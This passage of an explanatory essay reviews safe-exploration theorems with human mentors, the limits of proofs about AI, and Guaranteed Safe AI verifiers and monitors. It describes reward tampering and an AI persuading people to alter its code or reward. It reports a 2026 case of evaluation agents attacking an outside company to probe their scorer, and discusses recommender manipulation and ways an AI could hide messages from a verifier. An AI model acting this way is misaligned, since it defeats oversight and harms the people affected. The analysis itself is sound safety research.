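They also need an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor would choose some action in one situation, then taking that action in a situation at distance d lowers the probability of survival by at most L × d, compared with what the mentor would do there. For example, if the mentor carries a pan at 0.50 on the temperature scale and L is 1, carrying a pan at 0.51 adds at most 0.01 to the risk. The distance must reflect whatever matters for safety. In the 2025 paper's example, if the risk of cancer rose abruptly once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would have to count as far apart. Without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's rule comes from a simple class.

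The algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard learning method called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It then picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and proposes that policy's action. The robot also asks the mentor at random times to keep the weights up to date.

The second part checks the proposed action before the robot takes it. The robot searches its stored cases for one within a set distance of the present case in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor what they would do, does that, and stores the answer as a new case.

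Hedge limits the number of mistakes but doesn't prevent a fatal one. The check limits the harm from each mistake, because the robot only takes actions that the mentor chose in a similar situation. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the total extra risk. The robot must be able to measure how far the present situation is from the stored ones, but it doesn't need to know L.

### Three reductions from survival to reward

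A robot that always waits may survive forever but be of no use. Plaut and colleagues' paper left open whether a robot in a world with irreversible actions and no resets can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* shows that it can, in three steps that each turn a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

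The first step takes any learner that is shown the right answer at every time step. The robot runs this learner but asks the mentor on only k of the T time steps on average, chosen at random, and updates the learner only on those. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k time steps, the robot makes at most (T/k) × R(k) on average in T time steps. Suppose the robot works for a million time steps and asks on 100,000 of them. If the mentor's rules have a Littlestone dimension of 1, the original learner makes at most one mistake, so the robot makes at most ten on average.

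The second step adds the check for similar cases, as in the earlier paper. If the robot accepts cases within a distance of 0.01 and L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.01 to the risk, so ten mistakes add at most 0.1.

The third step is a proof that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. In the house example, the mentor and the robot start in identical houses and work separately, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the robot's. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the robot reaches Hell, the regret grows at every later step. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts by adding and subtracting the reward the mentor would earn at each step in the states the robot visits. The first part is the loss from choosing worse actions in the same states, which is small because the robot makes few mistakes and each is mild. The second is the loss from being in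 worse states.

They bound this second part by treating any departure from the mentor's course as if it were a catastrophe. They can do this because the robot never observes the payoffs, so the survival bound holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones chosen to track the robot's movements between states. If the total chance of departing from the mentor's course is at most 0.1, the robot loses at most a tenth of the available reward, or 100,000 points over a million steps. In general, the regret is at most (T + 1) times the bound on total extra risk. A risk bound that grew like √T would be useless here, because multiplying it by T would give a regret bound larger than the total reward.

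The robot doesn't use a reward signal, so errors in one can't affect it. As with Abbeel and Ng's method, the bound applies directly to the resident's true reward, whatever it is. One version of the theorem doesn't require similar states to have similar rewards, as long as actions have similar effects in those states. However, the bound compares the robot with its mentor, so unlike Kosoy's robot, this one has no guarantee of ever doing better than the person it asks.

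### The bounds over a million steps

If n numbers describe each state, the agent best balances asking against risk by asking at random on about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) steps and accepting stored cases within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)). The total extra risk and the average regret per step are then both of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table omits constants and logarithms.

| | 2 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
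| Total extra risk over a million steps | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Requests for help | 100,000 | 870,000 |
| Distance at which a case counts as similar | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Steps needed to bring the risk down to 0.1 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰² |

In two dimensions, such as a pan's temperature and how full it is, the robot asks for help on a tenth of its steps and keeps at least about 90% of the mentor's survival probability, if the mentor is perfectly safe. In 50 dimensions, it asks on 87% of its steps and the bound guarantees almost nothing. To have a stored case within 0.01 of every possible situation, the robot would need on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ cases, so it has to rely on cases that are not very similar to its current situation. Describing a house in any detail would take far more than 50 numbers.

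The constants can matter in two dimensions too. The rule with a single temperature limit has a VC dimension of 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep presenting pans with temperatures ever closer to the limit. The proof therefore assumes that situations are spread out rather than chosen by an adversary, and the bound gains a factor of d log T + 1/σ, where d is the VC dimension and σ measures how spread out the situations are. With d = σ = 1, this factor is about 15 after a million steps, which raises the bound from 0.1 to a vacuous 1.5. The bound falls below 1 after about 40 million steps, or 76 years.

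The 2024 paper has slightly different exponents, T^(−1/(2n+1)) for risk and T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) for requests. In two dimensions, these give a risk of 0.06 with 250,000 requests, which is slightly more risk and less than half as many requests as with the older settings. Neither version is useful in 50 dimensions.

These rates are so slow because the exponent comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, not because mistakes are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which every mistake is recoverable. They also suggest that giving the robot examples before it starts could improve the bounds considerably, since it currently learns only from its own questions.

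### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a Bayesian agent that needs no measure of similarity. The agent assigns a probability to every world-model in an infinite list, which could include every computable environment. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models, whereas UCRL2 plans for the best plausible world.

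A pessimistic agent explores very little, so this one also has a mentor. At each step, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. If this exceeds the value of the agent's own pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act whenever its own plan's worst-case value is zero.

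Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove a safety theorem about events that have never happened, such as the robot mixing two particular cleaning products. For any such event, if β is close enough to 1, the robot will probably never be the first to make it happen, although the mentor might be.

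The proof compares the true world with a second model that is identical until the event happens and never gives reward after that. Until then, both predict the same observations, so data can't make the second model less plausible relative to the truth. If β is large enough, the second model is among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

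The theorem covers dangers that nobody has thought to describe. For example, a robot that has never taken the resident's phone would probably not take it to enter high ratings, because in one plausible world doing so would end its reward for good. The theorem requires only that a program could recognise the event within the time and memory limits that define the list of models.

β may need to be extremely close to 1, though. The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the ratio of the twin's initial probability to w. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹¹. The designers don't have to describe the event, but they need some idea of how small c is, which depends on the event. A larger β also makes the agent avoid new events that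 would have been welcome.

Even so, the agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. For any β, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

This guarantee gives no rate, so the agent may take any length of time to become as good as its mentor. It also compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's present situation onward, so earlier damage does not count. The safety theorem helps prevent the first disaster of a given kind but does not limit repeats. The agent's lists must include both the true world and the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple, and that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments as general as theirs.

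### What the robot and its mentor have to provide

The three approaches replace the assumption that mistakes are recoverable with different assumptions about the world and the mentor.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | A finite list of MDPs with finitely many states | Any MDP in which the mentor's actions carry over to similar states | A countable list, such as all computable worlds |
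| Known in advance | The list and the reward function | A class containing the mentor's policy, and how similar states are | Initial probabilities for worlds and mentors |
| Comparator | The best policy, from the start | The mentor, from the start | The mentor, from the present situation |
| Requirement for the mentor | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | None, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor | A policy on the agent's list |
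| Rate | (1 − γ)^(1/4) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) per step | None |

Plaut and colleagues, comparing their result with earlier work, describe Kosoy's bound as growing linearly with the number of states. Kosoy's theorem depends on the number of hypotheses instead, though a larger house may well need more hypotheses. The more important difference is how the robot recognises an unfamiliar situation. Kosoy's robot compares what its hypotheses predict, so it can be badly wrong if none of them is true. The robot in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* measures the distance between situations, which can badly mislead it when two of them look alike but differ in the one respect that matters.

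All three need a mentor who can respond immediately. 100,000 requests over two years of continuous work is about one every ten minutes. The rate is lower over a longer working life, but in two dimensions the working life must be 64 times as long to halve the rate.

The mentor must also be very safe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per minute has only a 37% chance of surviving a million minutes. A robot with a regret of 0.1 could then have just a 27% chance of surviving that long. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

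In these models the robot asks the mentor what to do, which demands less of the mentor than watching the robot and stepping in. Cohen and Hutter note that people may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never do it themselves. For example, a resident who has never mixed bleach with drain cleaner can keep a robot safe by cleaning the bath as usual, without knowing that the mixture is poisonous.

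## Whether the assumptions hold outside the model

All the bounds so far are proved for mathematical models. In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains the limits of such proofs with the theorem that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1, which follows from the definitions of the integers and of addition. Mathematicians can make their axioms true by choosing them, but a proof that a robot benefits its owner applies to the real world only if its axioms are true of an actual robot and an actual person.

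### The rigid beam

Engineers often reason about imaginary worlds. Russell's example is an analysis that assumes a beam is rigid. No real beam is, but the assumption lets an engineer calculate the forces on the beam and then check how far they would bend a real steel one. If the steel beam would hardly bend, the analysis should hold for the real structure too.

This reasoning can fail when forces push on the beam from both ends. A slight bend then gives the forces more leverage, which bends the beam further. In the standard formula, compression multiplies a small existing bend by 1/(1 − P/P_c), where P is the load and P_c is the load at which the beam buckles. At a tenth of the buckling load, the bend grows by 11%, but at nine tenths it grows tenfold. The engineer has to start again and model the beam as flexible. That model is still an idealisation, because real beams have tiny flaws that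 can grow into cracks.

Errors in some of learning theory's assumptions also matter more than errors in others. If the feedback reward is wrong by up to 0.01 per minute, the household robot's gap grows by at most 2 points. But Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny mistake about the resident's discount factor can reverse the inferred ranking of policies.

Russell compares the assumption that people are rational to the rigid beam, and says it is probably much worse. One of his examples lets us calculate how far this assumption can be relaxed. A robot can book a hotel for its owner, Harriet, and considers every value of the booking to her between −40 and +60 equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first and Harriet always decides correctly, there is a 60% chance that she approves a booking worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

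Suppose that Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the stakes. Asking is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, where the 8 is the 40% chance of a bad booking multiplied by its average loss of 20. This is more than 10 as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time, so the robot still has reason to ask even if she makes many random errors. But a robot that is wrongly sure that the booking is worth at least 10 sees no benefit in asking, even if Harriet never makes mistakes.

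When a proof of safety fails, Russell warns against rescuing it with stronger assumptions, such as the assumption that the machine's code never changes. He would rather change the design so that the machine has no incentive to modify critical parts of its code. A few assumptions are unavoidable, and he calls them "otherwise we might as well go home" assumptions. Two examples are that the universe follows fairly constant laws and that people care about what happens.

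### Side channels

A correct security proof may not protect a real system if the proof's assumptions don't hold. In cryptography, a system for sending passwords may be provably secure, but an attacker may still work out the password from the sound of the keyboard or the voltage on the power line. The proof assumes a purely digital process, whereas a real computer makes noise and draws power. One defence against these side-channel attacks is to write code that causes the same voltage fluctuations whatever the message is. This blocks the attack through the power line, but not attacks through channels nobody has thought of.

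Russell expects similar attacks on proofs about AI. Even if designers prove that a robot's learning algorithm can't overwrite its own program, the robot might still learn to persuade a person to change the program for it.

### The agent inside its environment

Most mathematical models put the agent outside its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards. For AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the environment is the board. No move can affect the code that determines the winner, so the program can't tamper with its reward.

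Russell imagines a much more intelligent version of AlphaGo that wonders where its opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it discovers the computer it runs on and then the people outside. It communicates with them through patterns of stones and persuades them to change its reward signal so that it always wins. The model treats AlphaGo as separate from its reward, but that separation lasted only while the program was too limited to get around it.

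A robot that can reach its own hardware causes several problems for a bound:

- The feedback reward becomes something that the robot's actions can change. The corrupt-reward MDP allows for false readings, but the guarantees for it assume that the robot's actions don't alter the corruption.
- V(π, r) is the value of following policy π forever. A robot that rewrites its program may stop following π.
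- Bounded optimality compares programs on a fixed machine. If the robot can install a second processor, the theorem has to specify whether the comparator can do so too.

Including the robot's hardware in the state of the environment would make the UCRL2 bound extremely large, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of states and 8 megabytes of memory alone have 2 to the power of 2²⁶ possible contents. The robot also can't store a complete model of its own memory and still have room for a model of the house.

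A robot that treats ratings only as evidence, as Russell recommends, gains nothing by faking them, because fake ratings contain no information. But it can still be badly wrong if its only evidence is corrupt, as in the mansion example by Everitt and colleagues.

Recent evidence suggests that the separation between an agent and the source of its reward can fail in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked an outside company, apparently to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. These agents could investigate the scorer and try to influence it, so a theorem that assumes the scorer is out of reach would not have applied to them. The incident doesn't refute such a theorem, nor does it establish that the agents wanted a high score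 for its own sake or how often other agents would behave this way.

### When preferences change

Even if the robot stays within the model, a bound on the gap requires a fixed true reward. Suppose the resident enjoys gardening. The robot can help in the garden or steer the resident towards television until the resident prefers that to gardening. The table gives each policy's value under the resident's present preferences and under those the resident would have after the robot promoted television.

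| Policy | Value by present preferences | Value by later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Help in the garden | 80 | 80 |
| Promote television | 30 | 95 |

Promoting television has a gap of 50 by present preferences and none by the later preferences, while gardening has none by present preferences and a gap of 15 by the later ones. A proof could require the gap to be small by both standards, but whichever of these two policies the agent follows, its gap is at least 15 by one of them.

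Russell argues that social media recommendation systems already change people in this way. A system designed to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but it can get more clicks by making their preferences more predictable. He suggests that it may push people towards more extreme political views because their clicks are then easier to predict. This would be a success if value were measured by clicks.

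Holding the resident's present preferences fixed would remove the robot's reason to manipulate them, but it would also count welcome changes, such as learning to enjoy opera, as losses. Another proposal is to ask people which kinds of change they accept. The resident might be happy for new experiences to change their tastes, but not for the robot to wear them down with repeated suggestions. A proof would then need a formal definition of manipulation, and the robot could also try to influence the resident's preferences about change. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell describes changeable preferences as a major philosophical problem on which researchers are making some progress.

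### Conflicts within one person

A person can have conflicting preferences even at a single moment. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell lists the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "two selves" among the complications of real people. One self experiences each moment, and the other remembers the whole experience and uses that memory to make later choices. The memory often depends heavily on the experience's worst moment and its end.

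Suppose the robot can vacuum for ten minutes, with an annoyance of 6 per minute, and then either stop or sweep more quietly for five minutes, with an annoyance of 3 per minute. The total annoyance is 60 if it stops and 75 if it sweeps. But if the resident remembers the average of the worst minute and the last one, the remembered annoyance is 6 if the robot stops and only 4.5 if it sweeps. The resident therefore asks for the longer routine next time, even though it causes more annoyance in total.

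The bounds for MDPs assume that value is a sum of rewards for separate steps, which matches the experiencing self. A designer can account for the remembering self by including the worst annoyance so far in the state and giving a reward at the end. But the designer can't use the mathematics to decide which self the robot should serve, and the gap may be zero for one and large for the other.

### Conflicts between people

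Russell argues that a machine only has to predict people's values, not adopt them, as a chef learns to cook for customers with different tastes. This is his reply to the objection that a machine can't have the right values because human cultures and individuals have such different ones. He thinks learning eight billion sets of preferences is less hopeless than it sounds, because people have a lot in common and machines can share what they learn.

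Even an agent that predicted everyone's preferences perfectly would have to decide how to weigh them against each other. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Russell's slides summarise, limits the ways to do this. If people have the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of their values.

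The weights given to each person's value can determine whether the robot has a gap. Suppose one thermostat policy has a value of 90 for Ann and 20 for Ben, while a compromise has a value of 60 for each. With equal weights, the averages are 55 and 60, so a robot that chooses the compromise has no gap. If Ann's weight is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, the averages are 76 and 60, and the same robot has a gap of 16.

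Different beliefs complicate this further. The slides cite a result by Critch, Russell and Desai, under which people's weights come to depend on whose predictions prove correct. Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and Ann thinks the chance of a cold winter is 80% while Ben thinks it is 40%. If the winter is cold, Ann's weight becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. If it is mild, her weight falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or one quarter. Both may agree to this in advance, since each expects to do well. But the comparator then favours whoever forecasts better, which a household might not consider fair.

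Adding up welfare has other difficulties. Robert Nozick described a "utility monster" who gets so much more satisfaction from everything than anyone else that maximizing a weighted sum of welfare would give this person nearly all the resources. Russell also mentions the "Somalia problem", in which a robot that counts everyone equally might leave its owner to help people in far greater need, so nobody would buy it. He also proposes giving no weight to preferences such as sadism or envy. Designers would have to decide how to handle each of these issues before anyone could calculate a gap, because each decision changes the true reward.

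In his talk, Russell conjectures that many machines, each solving an assistance game, would not get in each other's way. He says nobody has yet formulated or proved this properly. Shared goals remove conflict between machines but don't guarantee coordination, so any such theorem would have to deal with cases like that of the two components, which both received the correct reward and still stayed with the worse coordinate system.

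### Whether trained networks fit the theorems

Russell's proposed theorem assumes that someone has specified the machine's components and how they connect. Some alignment researchers object that powerful AI may come from learning alone, with few designed parts. Engineers would choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but they would not specify what each part of the trained network does. Proofs about designed components would then apply to little of the system.

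A related objection concerns what reward does in training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update to the network is

learning rate × reward × direction that makes the chosen action more probable.

Doubling the reward for an action has the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that action. The reward strengthens whatever the network just did, and this can happen without the network representing the reward or trying to get more of it. If the household robot never took the resident's phone during training, no update directly rewarded it for doing so. On this view, it is a mistake to call the reward the robot's goal.

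This objection weakens the argument that a capable agent will inevitably seize control of its reward signal, because that argument assumes the agent is trying to maximise the signal. It also weakens any guarantee that relies on the agent searching for the policy with the highest reward, as the one for UCRL2 does.

Russell accepts that researchers have no clear definition of a machine's purpose. For example, near the end of a game, AlphaGo picks a winning move if there is one. But if it calculates that it will lose against perfect play, it moves more or less at random instead of setting traps as a player determined to win would. Russell concludes that arguments beginning "suppose that robot R has purpose P" are useful for intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines. The gap at least avoids this difficulty, because it measures a machine's behaviour and doesn't require a definition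 of its purpose.

Russell blames AI companies' choice of technology for the lack of guarantees. In his talk, he imagines an aviation industry that tried to carry passengers by breeding ever larger birds. In tests, the birds ate their passengers or dropped them in the ocean, so regulators asked for proof that they were safe. The breeders lobbied Congress to remove the regulations and went ahead. Russell would build AI from components that engineers understand, so that they could analyse the whole system as they do an aeroplane. Whether such systems can match trained networks is still unknown, and critics who expect learning alone to succeed have little reason to think that developers will switch.

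### Checking the output instead of the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposes a family of designs that could work even if nobody understands the network. Ammann, another co-author, describes their common structure in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A world model predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier checks the AI's output against both before it can affect the world.

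In a comment on Ammann's post, co-author Steve Omohundro describes a strict version. The network can do any computation, but it must provide a proof that each plan meets the specification. A simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and blocks the plan if the proof fails.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Ammann argues that the model can be imprecise as long as its errors are on the safe side, which she calls sound overapproximation. Suppose the model predicts only that a hob will stay below 50 degrees. This is enough to approve the plan if the safety limit is 60, but if the limit is 45, the verifier has to reject it, even if the hob would never go above 30. A model that allowed any temperature would always be sound, but its bound would be vacuous, so the verifier could approve nothing.

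Critics doubt that anyone can build models that are both sound and useful for complicated systems. One critique argues, for example, that predicting whether a virus can infect people would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, although this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Omohundro would avoid the prediction by letting machines make only DNA sequences that a safety board had approved.

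The critics have a stronger case when the system includes people. One commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann concedes that the approach suits well-understood systems, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. A household robot falls somewhere in between, because designers could model the hob but not everything the robot might persuade the resident to do.

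To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer would be correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can send at most one bit per question. But if people ask it a thousand questions, the pattern of refusals could carry a thousand bits, enough for a message of 125 characters. Most household tasks have many acceptable solutions, so designers would also need a rule that selects exactly one.

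### How much a guarantee would cover

Martinez Suñe rejects Andrew Dickson's claim that supporters of these designs expect to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. The specification can include probabilities, so the result may be a limit on the chance of harm. Ammann also proposes safeguards in case the model is wrong. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller if they diverged. In one such design, the verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead that the backup could still recover, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. This depends on having a reliable backup and knowing which situations are recoverable, and a robot in a house with unmarked valves doesn't know which are.

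One sceptic, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, responds that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" with a real guarantee. This seems too strong, because the proof applies only if its model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. An engineer might likewise calculate the load on a bridge and also measure how far it bends. But because the approach needs both, "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name, as a commenter who works on the approach also suggests.

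The same sceptic's more serious complaint is that supporters use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees on advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. The sceptic also calls the approach "vaporware" because it lacks a convincing demonstration. Another commenter replies that less than a year had passed since the paper appeared and that several funded projects should test it. Ammann adds that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that secure software alone would reduce the risk. She also expects AI to make formal proofs much easier to produce. That would help the verifier, but people would still need to know that the world model and the specification are right.

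Even a successful guarantee of this kind would prove less than Russell's theorem does. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a fire is at most 0.001, and that a fire would lose the resident at most 100 points. Fires then add at most 0.1 to the expected gap. The guarantee doesn't limit the rest of the gap, so a robot that never does anything useful might pass every check.

This weaker aim has the advantage of not requiring a complete true reward. In his talk, Russell argues that "safe" is too vague to prove and proposes red lines instead, such as an AI breaking into other computers or copying itself without permission. People who disagree about the thermostat can still agree on most red lines. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems wouldn't cross these lines. He also proposes hardware that runs software only if it comes with a proof the hardware can check, a technique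 called proof-carrying code.

### Safety cases

AI laboratories have also proposed safety cases for their most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence might include test results, monitoring, expert judgement and limits on what the system can access. A theorem's conclusion follows with certainty from its assumptions, but a laboratory making a safety case must also persuade reviewers that the assumptions are reasonable and the evidence is sufficient.

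A manufacturer might report that its robot worked for 3,000 days in test houses without causing a fire. If the days are independent and similar to those in real homes, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the chance of a fire is at most about 1 in 1,000 per day. But a daily risk of 1 in 1,000 means a 97% chance of at least one fire in ten years. The manufacturer would need much more testing or another kind of evidence, such as a proof that the robot can't turn on the gas. If the safety case relied on such a proof, it would also have to show that the proof describes the actual gas valve and that the robot can't get the resident to turn it on.

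Ammann argues that formal guarantees also have a political advantage. Rival companies or governments can check a proof without trusting each other, while a claim based on tests may require them to share sensitive data about the model. But they would first have to agree that the world model and the specification are right, which a proof can't establish.
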